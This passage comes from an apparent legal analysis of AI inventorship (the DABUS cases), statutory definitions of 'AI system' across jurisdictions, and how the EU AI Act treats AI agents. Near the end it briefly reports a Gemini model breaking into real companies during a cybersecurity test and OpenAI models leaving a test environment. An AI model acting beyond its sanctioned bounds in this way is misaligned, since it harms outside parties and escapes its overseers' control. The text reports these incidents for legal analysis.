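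Thaler believed that he was translating the wording the German judges had accepted, but the board doubted this, with good reason. The German phrase was that he had caused DABUS *die Erfindung zu generieren*, to generate the invention. A person can use a tool to generate something, but American law uses "conceive" for what only an inventor does.

Thaler also tried the exact German wording at the EPO, without success. The German judges had read it as naming DABUS only as the means that Thaler used. The EPO's board found it unclear because he had written it on EPO Form 1002, which applicants use when they are not the inventor, or not the only one. A name alone on that form might do no harm, but the board could not be certain whether a name followed by a reference to a machine designated one inventor or two. The German form is also for applicants who are the sole inventor, and Thaler had stated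 on its second page that the inventor was the applicant.

The forms do differ, but a lot depends on that difference. The German phrase grammatically describes Thaler, and the board had just held that a machine cannot be an inventor, so the reading it feared would have had no legal effect. The board's better argument is that the inventor's identity must be certain, because the right to the patent begins with the inventor. The German and European rulings differ on how much doubt an applicant may leave on a form, not on whether Thaler could be the inventor.

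In January 2026, less than four weeks before the hearing, Thaler submitted only his name. The board refused to consider the submission. At the earlier hearing before the EPO's examiners, the chairman had twice invited him to file another request, and he had declined.

### Who owns the patent, and who can attack it

These standards also affect which company owns the invention. Suppose a chemist at a drug company uses an AI that a software firm trained on carefully chosen data, and the AI proposes a molecule. Most Swiss scholars would call the chemist the inventor if she recognised the molecule's value, though some would name whoever assembled the data. A German court might find that both people had significantly influenced the result, and an American court might find that neither had conceived it. The molecule could then belong to the drug company in Switzerland, to both companies in Germany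 and to nobody in the United States. The companies can settle ownership in Switzerland and Germany by contract in advance, but a contract cannot make anyone an inventor under American law.

The consequences of naming the wrong person also differ. In Germany, a mistake has no direct effect on the application. Someone who believes they are the true inventor can demand that the applicant transfer the right and agree to correct the name. In the United States, the patent itself may be at risk. According to 商傳媒, Nixon Peabody expects defendants in patent cases to argue that the invention had no human inventor. A patent's claims are the numbered statements that define what it covers, and the firm reads *Fortress Iron v. Digger Specialties* as a warning that one claim without a human inventor could invalidate the whole patent, including claims to which people did contribute. This is the firm's prediction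 about how courts will extend the decision to AI, and it explains why the firm advises matching every claim with at least one person and keeping records of what that person did.

Few offices will notice a problem before then, and the American one presumes that the people named are the inventors. When Lord Kitchin asked what would have happened if Thaler had simply named himself, the British office's lawyer answered that nothing would have. Thaler complained to the High Court that he was worse off for having been open, and the judge agreed that a less candid applicant would have met no objection. *No take-backs for Thaler on AI inventorship claim* (2025), on the intellectual property blog IPKat, called him a victim of his own honesty. The law firm Mishcon de Reya likewise observed in *The inventor identity crisis* (2025) that applicants who keep quiet about AI may avoid trouble.

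This makes it hard to tell how well the system is working. The Swiss judges cited a government report which concluded from the rapid growth in applications for AI-based inventions that patent law was coping. The numbers would look the same if many applicants were naming people who had done very little. Tappin suggested that legislators might consider requiring applicants to disclose that an AI generated their invention, and he believed that the US patent office (USPTO) already required this. The guidance the USPTO published three months later contains no such requirement. If disclosure were required, rivals would at least know which patents to examine, but without an agreed standard for the human contribution they would not know what to look for.

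### Declarations that cross borders

Thaler defended his explanations to the EPO partly by arguing that falsely claiming to be an inventor is a crime in countries such as the United States. The board did not rule on the point. If he is right about American law, a statement he must make to get a European patent might be false, and punishable, in the United States.

The argument is weaker than it looks, because "inventor" is a legal category and a person can belong to it in one country and not in another. When Thaler names himself in Switzerland, he says that he is the inventor under Swiss law, and a Swiss court has held that he is. He could still refuse to sign an American declaration, on the ground that he did not conceive the invention in the way American law requires. He would lose the American patent, but he would not have to lie. The German judges, answering a similar complaint about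 the duty to tell the truth, held that an applicant can honestly name a person even when an AI contributed substantially, and need only judge the matter on what he knows.

Thaler has a stronger case in places where no court has said how much a person must contribute to count as an inventor. In England and at the EPO, an applicant in his position can't be sure whether he is the inventor. But an applicant who discloses the facts to his lawyers and gives a reasonable answer to an unsettled legal question may be wrong without being dishonest. The uncertainty is a good reason to ask for a clearer standard, but not to name somebody else as the inventor on the same form.

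Statements of fact are riskier for an applicant than the word "inventor" because they mean the same thing in every country. If an applicant tells the EPO that an AI conceived the invention with no human help, a company he later sues in the United States will want to show that statement to the court. Tappin left open whether the British patent office may rely on what an applicant has said in related applications. Thaler won in Switzerland because the judges found that he had recognised the invention, but his addendum in London credited the machine with recognising it.

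Under American priority rules, even an applicant who has said nothing false can lose an earlier filing date. Priority lets someone who files in one country file in others soon afterwards and keep the first date, so that nothing published in between counts against them. The USPTO accepts a foreign priority date only if the two applications name at least one human inventor in common. An American application therefore can't claim the date of a foreign one that names only an AI. If the foreign application names both an AI and a person, the applicant can list just the person in the United States and keep the earlier date.

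The case is harder when all the possible inventors are human. A company might first file in Switzerland, naming the employee who trained the system and spotted the result, and then find that under American law the inventor is a colleague who worked out the final design. The two applications would share no inventor, so the American one would lose its priority date even though both were truthful. The safest course is to start with the American standard, which appears to be the strictest, and name whoever meets it in the first filing too.

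## What counts as an "AI system"

None of the DABUS rulings depended on a definition of AI, because the judges held that an inventor must be a person. A statute written specifically for AI, however, must define the software it governs. A company whose product falls outside that definition has no obligations under the statute, though it may have some under general law, as Google did in Munich.

The EU AI Act defines "AI system" in Article 3(1), and the definition has applied since 2 February 2025. The fullest official explanation is *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system*, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means.

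### The seven elements of the EU definition

The Commission divides the definition into seven elements. The last column of the table lists what each element seems to exclude, based on the Commission's explanations and examples.

| Element | The Commission's reading | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-based | Runs on hardware and software, including quantum computers and living tissue that can compute | Almost nothing |
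| Autonomy | Has some independence from human involvement | Tools that people operate entirely by hand |
| Adaptiveness | Can learn and change its behaviour while in use | Nothing, because this element is optional |
| Objectives | Works towards goals that developers wrote down or that its behaviour reveals | Nothing obvious |
| Inference | Works out how to produce its output, using machine learning or encoded knowledge | Software that only carries out rules people wrote |
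| Outputs | Produces predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | Very little |
| Influence | Affects physical objects or digital spaces | Nothing obvious |

A system needs some autonomy to count as an AI system, but not much. It has enough if it can produce an output that no person controlled by hand or specified exactly, even when a person has to type in every input. A spam filter qualifies, though people who worry about machines acting alone usually have much more independence in mind.

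Inference is also necessary, and it decides most cases. A system infers an output from an input while people use it, but the term also covers the building stage, when developers' techniques derive a model from data or from knowledge that experts have written down. The European Commission gives most weight to the building stage, so whether a system can infer usually depends on how it was made. A system built with machine learning, or one that reasons from encoded facts and rules, normally can. It will nearly always be autonomous enough as well, since the Commission thinks inference and autonomy "go hand in hand".

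Adaptiveness is optional under the Act, which defines an AI system as one that "may" have it. A chatbot whose developers stopped training it before release still counts as an AI system. Matthias's argument about machines that keep learning after delivery therefore applies to only some of the systems the Act covers.

### What the guidelines leave out

The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, exclude simpler traditional software and systems that run on rules "defined solely by natural persons". The European Commission sorts the excluded systems into four groups.

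Systems in the first group only improve or speed up established optimisation methods. The Commission's examples include weather models that use machine learning to approximate how clouds behave and feed the result into ordinary physics equations, and satellites that predict network traffic to share out bandwidth. The second group is basic data processing, such as searching a database for last month's customers or charting sales by region. The third is classical heuristics, which are rules of thumb that find a good enough answer quickly. The Commission's example is a chess program that searches possible moves and scores positions by a fixed formula. The fourth is simple predictors, such as software that forecasts tomorrow's temperature by averaging last week's temperatures.

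Some of these systems use machine learning, and the Commission concedes that some can infer "in a narrow manner". It still excludes the optimisation systems because they don't go beyond basic data processing, and it treats long use of a method as a sign of this. But Article 3(1) contains no test of age or sophistication, and a model that learned from data does not run on rules written solely by people. A court that kept to the text could therefore reject this part of the guidelines, so a company that relies on it is taking a risk.

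Parts of the guidelines are also hard to reconcile. The Commission lists "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that make software AI, then excludes the chess program, which works by searching. It calls early expert systems for medical diagnosis a prominent example of AI, but later refers to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining the difference. The Commission warns against applying the definition mechanically, which is sensible but gives little help to a company deciding whether to hire a compliance team.

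### Four families of definitions

Most of the EU wording came from elsewhere. *Defining Technologies of Our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), a handbook for legislators from the US-based Aspen Institute's Aspen Digital programme, sorts legal definitions of AI into four families by origin. Drafters often borrow from more than one.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a forum of mostly wealthy countries, adopted a non-binding definition of an AI system in 2019. It covered machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined objectives". In 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, the OECD revised the definition to cover a system that has "explicit or implicit objectives" and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", including content. The EU definition closely follows this revision. The US Congress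 put the 2019 version into the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 and has not updated it to match. The Act adds that AI perceives environments, turns those perceptions into models by automated analysis, and uses the models to propose options.

The first federal definition of AI in the United States is in the defence budget act for 2019. It has five parts, and a system needs to meet only one. The first covers systems that work in unpredictable circumstances without much human oversight, or that learn from data. The second covers systems that solve tasks requiring human-like abilities, and the third covers systems designed to think or act like a human. The fourth covers techniques, including machine learning, that approximate a cognitive task. The fifth covers systems designed to act rationally, and mentions an "intelligent software agent" without defining the term.

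Mark Dalton, who wrote the handbook's entry on this act, explains that the Department of Defense needed a shared vocabulary for planning and budgets, and that the definition set out what a senior official would oversee. The definition's breadth did little harm there, because a program that counted as AI gained funding and attention but no new legal duty. Problems arise when legislators copy the definition into a regulation. Dalton thinks that even in its original use, it lets people relabel ordinary software as AI to win money.

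Automated-decision definitions start from what people use the software for. They began with the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill that members of the US Congress introduced in 2019 and have revived since without passing it. The 2022 text covers any system, software or process that uses computation and whose result serves as a basis for a decision or judgment. Critics object that such definitions would cover a spreadsheet. Cavello answers that a spreadsheet matters a great deal if somebody uses it to make an important decision about a person.

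The AI Act separately defines general-purpose models as those that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. As a rough guide, the Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. There can be exceptions both above and below that number. This definition covers the model inside a product, while "AI system" refers to the product.

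### Colorado drops the term and Texas keeps it

In 2024 Colorado became the first American state to pass a comprehensive AI statute. The act modeled its definition of "artificial intelligence system" on the OECD's and placed duties on developers and users of high-risk systems. According to *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, businesses objected to the burden, and xAI, which makes Grok, sued in federal court to stop the state from enforcing the law. The act never took effect, and the governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026.

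The Colorado General Assembly's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), governs "automated decision-making technology", which it defines as technology that processes personal data and uses computation to produce output, such as a score or ranking, that somebody uses to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual. Its duties apply only when the output materially influences a consequential decision in one of seven areas, including jobs, housing, loans and health care. The National Law Review notes that the statute never uses the term "artificial intelligence".

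A program made of hand-written rules can be covered if it helps decide who gets a loan, because the statute's general definition does not mention machine learning. Davis Wright Tremaine reads the definition more narrowly, as leaving out many systems without machine learning. The statute's list of exclusions, which includes calculators and spell-checkers, does exempt some of these systems, but it exempts spreadsheets only if they need human analysis and don't use machine learning.

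The duties begin on 1 January 2027. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, requested at least twelve more months after the state publishes its final rules, and a narrower test of when an output materially influences a decision. The October draft kept the January date, and *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave that date in late November. Enforcement is less certain. In the xAI case, the attorney general agreed not to enforce the law until two weeks after the court ruled on a request for an injunction, and the agreement also covered any replacement law.

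The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*. An earlier text before the Texas Legislature had limited the term "AI" to machine learning and related technologies that use data to train statistical models. The enacted definition matches the one in Colorado's 2024 act word for word, though Colorado has since given up that wording.

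### South Korea, China and countries without a general AI statute

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, defines AI as the electronic implementation of human intellectual abilities such as learning, reasoning and understanding language. It defines an AI system much as the OECD does, as an AI-based system that infers results for a given goal with varying autonomy and adaptiveness.

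China's Interim Measures of 2023, which are binding rules on generative AI services, define generative AI technology but not AI in general. The definition covers models and related technology that can produce content such as text, images, audio and video. An ordinary credit-scoring program is outside the rules, however advanced it is.

Britain, Australia and South Africa appear to have no general AI statute, so their courts have no general statutory definition to apply. A 2023 Australian government discussion paper describes AI as an "engineered system", while a British government white paper on regulation lists general characteristics of AI without attempting a complete definition. Neither country has to define AI before applying its other laws to it. Ofcom could investigate X over Grok's images without deciding whether Grok was an AI system, because the Online Safety Act applies to services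 based on what they let users do.

### How much the definitions have in common

Two studies have compared definitions on a large scale. For *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (*Wayne Law Review*), Weitzel collected 100 entries from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies. He looked for enacted or adopted laws and policies specific to AI, using news reports, trackers, law firms' alerts, think tanks and searches by country. He then coded every word by hand and grouped the words into themes.

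Thirty-two of the 100 documents contained no definition, so the study compares only 68. Of the full 100, 54 mention autonomy or decision-making, 46 learning or adapting, 42 the generation of outputs and 36 some resemblance to humans. Only 31 mention inference or reasoning, so inference, the most important condition in EU law, is missing from more than half of the 68 definitions.

Weitzel finds that a quarter of the jurisdictions in his sample use definitions that would treat a sundial or a dollar-store calculator as AI. He reads each phrase as broadly as possible, so a sundial counts because it is an engineered system that produces an output. Judges seldom read statutes that way, but the concern has some basis, since Colorado's legislators excluded calculators by name. Weitzel says the sample isn't comprehensive, and it mixes binding laws with strategies and declarations, whose drafters had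 less reason to be precise.

In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) studied the origins of AI definitions. They screened 896 academic papers, 37 of which met their criteria, and reviewed more than 80 documents from governments, standards bodies and other organisations, concentrating on the EU, the United States and China. Most of the regulatory and standards definitions traced back to a few sources, above all the OECD's work and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*.

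This seems to conflict with the variety that Weitzel found, probably partly because his sample includes many national strategies from outside the three places Sun and colleagues concentrated on. More importantly, a copied definition can still be interpreted in different ways. For example, two contributors to the Aspen handbook read the verb "infer" differently. In her entry on the OECD's revision, Margaret Mitchell argues that rule-based programs can't be said to "infer", so the definition misses software that people ordinarily call AI, such as the early chatbot ELIZA. Rumman Chowdhury, writing about Colorado's 2024 act, which used the same verb, thinks it covered anything with inferential capabilities, "whether rule-based, statistical, or driven by machine learning". Texas law now uses the Colorado act's wording.

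### Three systems put to the test

Suppose a bank has three programs that could help it decide whom to lend to. The first is a credit score that uses logistic regression, a statistical method much older than modern AI. It calculates the probability that an applicant will repay as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b0 + b1x1 + b2x2 + …

Each x is a fact about the applicant, such as income or the number of missed payments, and each b is a weight. People choose the facts, but a calculation on the bank's past loans sets the weights.

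The second program is an expert system. Experienced loan officers wrote down their rules, for example that repayments should not exceed 40 per cent of income, and the program combines the rules to reach a recommendation. It learned nothing from data. The third is a general language-model assistant of the kind staff use to draft letters.

Courts have had little occasion to interpret these definitions, so the verdicts in the table rest on the wording and on published guidance.

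| Definition | Credit score | Expert system | Language-model assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with guidelines | Disputed, probably covered | Probably covered | Covered |
| OECD, 2023 revision | Covered | Disputed | Covered |
| US defence act | Probably covered | Covered | Covered |
| US initiative act of 2020 | Covered | Doubtful | Probably covered |
| Texas | Covered | Disputed | Covered |
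| Colorado, from January 2027 | Covered | Covered | Excluded unless somebody means it for such decisions |
| China's generative AI measures | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if offered to the public |

The credit score is the hardest case in EU law. Its weights come from records of who repaid, and the European Commission describes learning from labelled examples as supervised learning. Yet the Commission also names logistic regression as a well-established method when it excludes systems that speed up or approximate such methods. Read closely, that exclusion concerns software that helps to run a regression faster, whereas the bank's program predicts how a person will behave. The Act also lists credit scoring among its high-risk uses, and it would be strange to list the use but leave out one of the most common ways of doing it. The bank could reply that the list covers only credit scoring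 by AI systems, which leaves open whether its own program is one, and that the performance of such a simple formula is unremarkable. The reply has some force, but the bank would be relying on non-binding guidelines.

The expert system is hard to classify in the EU, where reasoning from encoded knowledge counts as inference but executing rules that people wrote doesn't. A program that chains dozens of rules to reach a conclusion nobody spelled out seems to be reasoning from encoded knowledge, while one that checks a single limit on repayments seems only to execute a rule. The American act of 2020 is hard to apply for a different reason, because it refers to models that come from automated analysis, and here the loan officers did the analysis themselves.

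The language-model assistant is an AI system under nearly every definition, but Colorado's law normally excludes it. The exclusion covers technology that gives people information or generates content in natural language, as long as nobody markets, configures or intends it for consequential decisions and its terms of use forbid them. If the bank starts asking the assistant to rank loan applicants, the exclusion no longer applies, even though the software is the same.

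### Which differences change a duty

Several of the differences in wording have almost no legal effect. The EU requires autonomy, the OECD notes in a separate sentence that systems vary in it, and Texas leaves it out. But the EU's threshold is so low that it is hard to think of a program that can infer and would still fail it. Adaptiveness makes no difference either, because no jurisdiction that copied the OECD definition requires it. The choice between "machine-based" and "engineered" doesn't matter for software.

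The change from "human-defined" to "explicit or implicit" objectives probably matters less than it seems to. Contributors to the handbook edited by Cavello and colleagues worry that the older phrase could miss AI agents that set their own goals. In Mitchell's example, someone asks a system to make a sandwich, and it decides for itself to fetch the bread. The system chose the intermediate step, but a person set the objective, so the older wording would cover it too. A harder case would be a system that took up a goal nobody had given it.

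A bank's obligations can depend on whether a law starts from technique or from use. If the bank's credit score is too simple to count as an AI system, as a lender in Frankfurt might argue, the AI Act would require nothing of the bank in relation to it. The bank could not make that argument in Colorado. From January it must tell applicants there that it uses such technology, explain any refusal and the program's part in it within 30 days, let them correct inaccurate data, and offer human review where that is commercially reasonable. A notice that the bank already has to send under federal credit law can replace the new notices if it contains the same information.

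Meeting the definition of an AI system often isn't enough to create legal duties. The European Commission expects that the vast majority of AI systems will have no duties under the Act, because the duties attach to prohibited practices, high-risk uses and certain cases where people need to know that they are dealing with AI. Texas's definition is at least as broad as the EU's, but for private companies the Texas act mostly prohibits intentional misconduct, such as deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A disparate impact, meaning a worse result for a protected group, does not by itself prove intent. If the bank's credit score accidentally disadvantaged one ethnic group, the bank would have an AI system in Texas but very likely no liability under the Texas act, though other discrimination laws might still apply.

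Definitions also differ on where a system ends. Almost half of the documents in Weitzel's sample call AI a "system", but none of the laws and policies he reviewed defines that word. He imagines a hiring app that works only with data from a weather app, because the employer needs fewer outdoor workers when it rains. If a system includes everything a product depends on, the makers of the weather app could be subject to rules for high-risk hiring software.

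The boundary between a model and a system also determines which company is responsible when one firm trains a model and another builds a product on it. Sun and colleagues propose defining a model as its trained parameters and architecture, and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. They apply the distinction to AlienChat, a Chinese chatbot app whose developers a court convicted of producing obscene material. The court placed the fault with the developers rather than the underlying model, because their additions to the model had drawn out the obscene replies. Under the AI Act, the same distinction would separate the model provider's duties from the product provider's.

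Another of their cases suggests that definitions don't explain every difference between countries. Clearview AI, an American company, built a facial recognition system on up to three billion images. It argued that its algorithm was a neutral component, separate from the database of faces. Clearview could keep operating in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia. Sun and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences in privacy law, which would have remained even if every country had defined an AI system the same way.

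## What counts as an "AI agent", and how much autonomy matters

A bank's language-model assistant that drafts letters for staff to send would become an AI agent if the bank let it look up accounts and send the letters itself. A language model only produces text, so developers make an agent by putting the model inside a program that runs it in a loop. The program gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as web search, an email account or a database connection. When the model outputs a request to use a tool, the program carries it out, adds the result to the text the model reads next, and runs the model again. The loop ends when the model marks the task complete or the program reaches a limit. Developers choose the tools, what the agent may do with each one (only read a database, for instance, or also change it), and which actions need a person's approval.

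### How public bodies describe agents

The European Commission's help desk page for companies, *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, reports broad agreement that an agent must be able to process input from its environment and take actions that may affect it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, published a report on "agentic AI" in January 2026. According to the law firm Slaughter and May's *ICO publishes report on agentic AI and its data privacy implications*, the ICO suggests defining agentic AI as a system that combines large language models with other tools and can probably work with various inputs, plan, reason, take actions and learn.

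The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, uses the term "agentic AI" more narrowly. It reserves the term for a system that coordinates several agents and calls a single one an "AI agent", according to *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026), a survey of official definitions. The description comes from *TechSonar*, an EDPS series that tries to anticipate technology trends.

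Two older documents don't mention agents separately, which is unsurprising because they predate the current kind of agent. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It describes AI systems in general as having "varying levels of autonomy", in arrangements that range from fully manual to fully autonomous. The 2020 edition of Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework classifies systems by how far people oversee and can override them. A system is "human-out-of-the-loop" if nobody oversees the execution of its decisions or can override it.

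### Why the Commission sees no need for a definition

The AI Act does not define "AI agent", and the European Commission believes it doesn't have to. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model and has some form of interface, which makes it an AI system, so the rules for general-purpose models and for AI systems both apply. The Commission says only "typically" because people use the term "AI agent" for different things, and it calls its views preliminary.

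Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, agree that an agent meets every element of the Act's definition of an AI system. They consider the omission of the term "agent" deliberate, since a law that defines systems by what they do doesn't need rewriting whenever engineers change the design. The argument is convincing on coverage, but it doesn't show that the Act's duties suit agents.

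The term has since entered the Act anyway, through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). This July amendment added a list of codes that certification bodies use to state which kinds of AI they are qualified to assess. One code is for emerging technologies "not covered by other codes, including Agentic AI". The amendment does not explain the term, and another code already covers systems based on general-purpose models, as most agents are. It is therefore hard to say which agents are left for the new code, though this affects certifiers more than the companies that make agents.

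The most specific official text on agents is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a non-binding explanation of Article 50 of the AI Act. Article 50 requires providers to make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI. For agents that make bookings, negotiate or buy things, the Commission also expects disclosure of the person the agent is acting for. This disclosure helps anyone who later needs to know whom to sue, but it goes further than the wording of Article 50, so a court might not enforce it. The Article 50 duty does not cover agents that only exchange data with other software, with no person at the other end.

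### Osmond and Jego's four errors

Osmond and Jego think official definitions misdescribe agents so badly that governments will regulate the wrong things. They compared eleven texts with documentation from six developers, including Anthropic, Google Cloud and OpenAI, and sorted the mistakes into four kinds.

| Error | What the drafters do | Main examples |
|---|---|---|
| Human terms | Describe the statistical prediction of text as reasoning, judging or deciding | ICO, Singapore, New Zealand, New South Wales, a European Commission report on the agentic AI market |
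| Counting agents | Treat agentic AI as several agents working together | EDPS, the same Commission report |
| Levels of autonomy | Treat autonomy as a scale | AI Act, OECD, NIST, Singapore |
| Learning and memory | Describe the retrieval of stored text as learning | New South Wales, New Zealand, Bank of Singapore |

The eleven texts include an academic paper about agents that obey treaties and a press release from the Bank of Singapore, and only the AI Act is binding law. The survey is therefore better evidence of how officials and companies talk about agents than of what the law requires.

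The objection to counting agents is sound, because a single model that can change a live database may do more damage than a dozen that only message each other. But the EDPS has not overlooked single agents, since it has a separate label for them.

Osmond and Jego are also right that the model inside a deployed agent usually stays fixed. Its apparent memory is stored text that the program adds to the model's input. They conclude that the system "has not changed at all", which is true of the model, but the system also includes the stored text, which does change. An agent that recorded a false complaint about a customer yesterday may refuse that customer a refund today because of it. Nannini and colleagues count accumulated memory as adaptiveness under the AI Act, and conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements.

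The complaint about describing AI in human terms is the weakest. Osmond and Jego expect that regulators who write about machines reasoning and deciding will try to govern an imaginary mind and neglect engineers' decisions about tools and permissions. They criticise the ICO for warning that an agent's purposes might be too wide, arguing that software cannot widen its own purpose. In data protection law, however, a purpose is an organisation's reason for using personal data, so the warning is most naturally read as addressing the organisation. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) quotes a passage in which the ICO insists that people, and so the organisations they work for, stay responsible for data processing even when an AI has agency. The ICO's loose vocabulary evidently hasn't led it to blame the machine. Osmond and Jego also use human terms in their own proposed definition, which describes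 agents as "perceiving context, planning".

### Is autonomy a matter of degree?

Osmond and Jego claim that autonomy has no levels. A chatbot runs its model once for each answer, while an agent runs its model in a loop and acts on the results, which they consider a difference in kind. In their view, laws that refer to "varying levels of autonomy" put chatbots and agents on one scale and separate them only by how closely a human is involved.

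Human involvement alone is a poor measure of the harm an AI system can do, because what the system has permission to do matters at least as much. An agent with permission to delete records can empty a database while a clerk is watching, but a chatbot without tools can't delete anything even when it runs unsupervised.

But autonomy still has degrees. Osmond and Jego themselves describe it as the absence of a human confirmation step between the model's output and the action. A company can require confirmation for every payment, for payments above €100, or for none. Agents under these three policies run in the same loop but differ in how much they do on their own. The proposed definition includes "minimal human intervention", which is a matter of degree. Osmond and Jego also warn that "Level 3" agents will escape if regulators treat only "Level 4 or 5" systems as agentic, which assumes a scale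 of autonomy.

Levels of autonomy would be useful to lawyers even if engineers had no use for them. A court deciding whether a manager was careless needs to know what the manager could have seen and stopped, and a manager who approves each payment can see and stop more than one who approves a monthly budget. Legislators may also want to require less supervision of an agent that reorders stationery than of one that trades shares.

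Under the EU's AI Act, a system's degree of autonomy can affect what its provider must do. The European Commission can designate a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk, which brings extra duties for the provider, and it says the model's level of autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. Nannini and colleagues report that a draft technical standard on risk management will also require providers to take the level of autonomy into account. The degree hardly matters for whether the Act applies at all, because the threshold for autonomy is so low.

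Nannini and colleagues name three things that determine most of an agent's duties: the field it works in, the kinds of external action it takes, and whose rights those actions affect. These duties do not depend on the agent's architecture or degree of autonomy. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk under the Act, while one that answers questions about deliveries usually is not, even if both run the same model in the same loop.

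Osmond and Jego worry that the law will not cover the permissions that make an agent dangerous. It may be too early to tell whether they are right. Nannini and colleagues expect the draft cybersecurity standard to deal with where developers should enforce limits on an agent's access, but they also cite a report by the Future Society, a think tank, predicting that the standards will probably not fully address the risks from agents. Most of the drafts were still confidential when Nannini and colleagues wrote in April.

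### An open model with a database

Suppose a Dutch online shop downloads an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can copy. The shop uses ready-made software to run the model in a loop and connects it to the order database to answer customers and issue refunds. One night the agent refunds hundreds of orders by mistake and deletes the records of thousands more.

Osmond and Jego use a very similar set-up to argue that the Act's division between provider and deployer collapses. They treat the provider as the creator of the underlying model. But under Article 3(3), the provider of an AI system is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name. For example, the European Commission classes an organisation that builds a chatbot for its own use as a provider. The shop is therefore the agent's provider. It is also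 the deployer, because it decides what the agent is for and how to use it, and the Commission accepts that one company can have both roles. The shop's employees are not separate deployers.

The model's maker may have duties as the provider of a general-purpose model, but it is not the provider of the agent. The author of the loop software supplied only a component. The Commission exempts the makers of open-source components from Article 50 if those components are not themselves AI systems.

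The roles change if the shop buys the agent from a software firm.

| What happens | Provider of the agent | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| The shop builds the agent and uses it | Shop | Shop |
| A software firm sells the agent under its own name, and the shop connects it to its database without modifying it | Software firm | Shop |
| The shop retrains the purchased agent and puts it into service under its own name | Shop for the new system, software firm for the original | Shop |

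Cases between buying an agent and retraining it are a grey area, where Osmond and Jego's emphasis on architecture is useful. If the shop writes a new tool that lets the purchased agent delete records, the tool may change what the agent can do far more than retraining would. The Commission describes an ordinary customer as one who needs no "modifications or additional components", which suggests that a new tool could make the shop a provider. But the Commission's only worked example of a modification is new training data.

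Under Article 25 of the Act, if the shop starts using a general agent to select job applicants, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and the original provider must normally cooperate and supply information. The European Union's amendment made breaches of the duty to cooperate punishable by fines.

Identifying the provider does not help the shop's customers much. Customer service is not normally a high-risk use, so the shop must mainly ensure that the agent tells people it is an AI and that software can detect its text as artificial. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But the shop could meet both duties and still lose every customer's order, and customers who want compensation must rely on other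 law.

The other frameworks don't place responsibility on anyone else. Under British data protection law, the ICO would hold a shop in the same position responsible. SCL's *ICO issues report on agentic AI*, a note from a British technology-law society, reports that organisations remain responsible for the agents they "develop, deploy or integrate". According to Wired-Gov's *New ICO 'Tech Futures' report on agentic AI*, the ICO expects difficulty where several companies supply parts of an agent, because it can be hard to tell the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which acts on the controller's behalf. A shop that runs the model on its own servers probably avoids that problem.

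The EDPS would call the shop's system an AI agent and not agentic AI, but that label doesn't affect who is responsible for it. Under Singapore's framework, the system would be human-out-of-the-loop if nobody could stop the refunds. NIST would expect the shop to have tested it. The guidance from Singapore and NIST is advisory and does not assign liability. Osmond and Jego object that testing cannot validate software that may take a different path each time. Testing can't cover every path, but the shop could have run the agent a thousand times on a copy of the database and counted the deletions.

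They also argue that the Act's references to "intended purpose" and "reasonably foreseeable misuse" don't work for agents, because an agent's intermediate steps are inherently unforeseeable. Yet they maintain that an agent's instructions and permissions strictly limit what it does. If the shop let the agent delete records, the shop could foresee that the agent might delete the wrong ones, even though nobody could predict which or when.

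### Agents that act before release

The Act's roles are harder to apply to agents that cause harm during testing, because the Act defines a provider as someone who places a system on the market or puts it into service. In September 2026 Google disclosed that a Gemini model taking a cybersecurity test had broken into three real companies, using guessed login details and information from the web. For *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Soares (2026) asked lawyers and officials whether the Act covers such incidents. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, replied that there is no clear consensus on how the powers of the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, apply to models still in testing.

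The Commission told Soares that providers of advanced models must manage systemic risks from the start of a model's large pre-training run until the model is retired. It has also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required after its models left a test environment in May and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. So the Commission seems to think at least the duties on the most advanced models cover tests.

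The Act is less clear about AI systems. It excludes testing before release, but the European Commission notes that this exclusion does not cover testing "in real world conditions". That phrase fits a planned trial better than an agent that was never supposed to leave the laboratory. A smaller company whose unreleased agent broke into someone's database might therefore have no duties under the Act, though it could still be liable under ordinary law.

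### Which duties apply now

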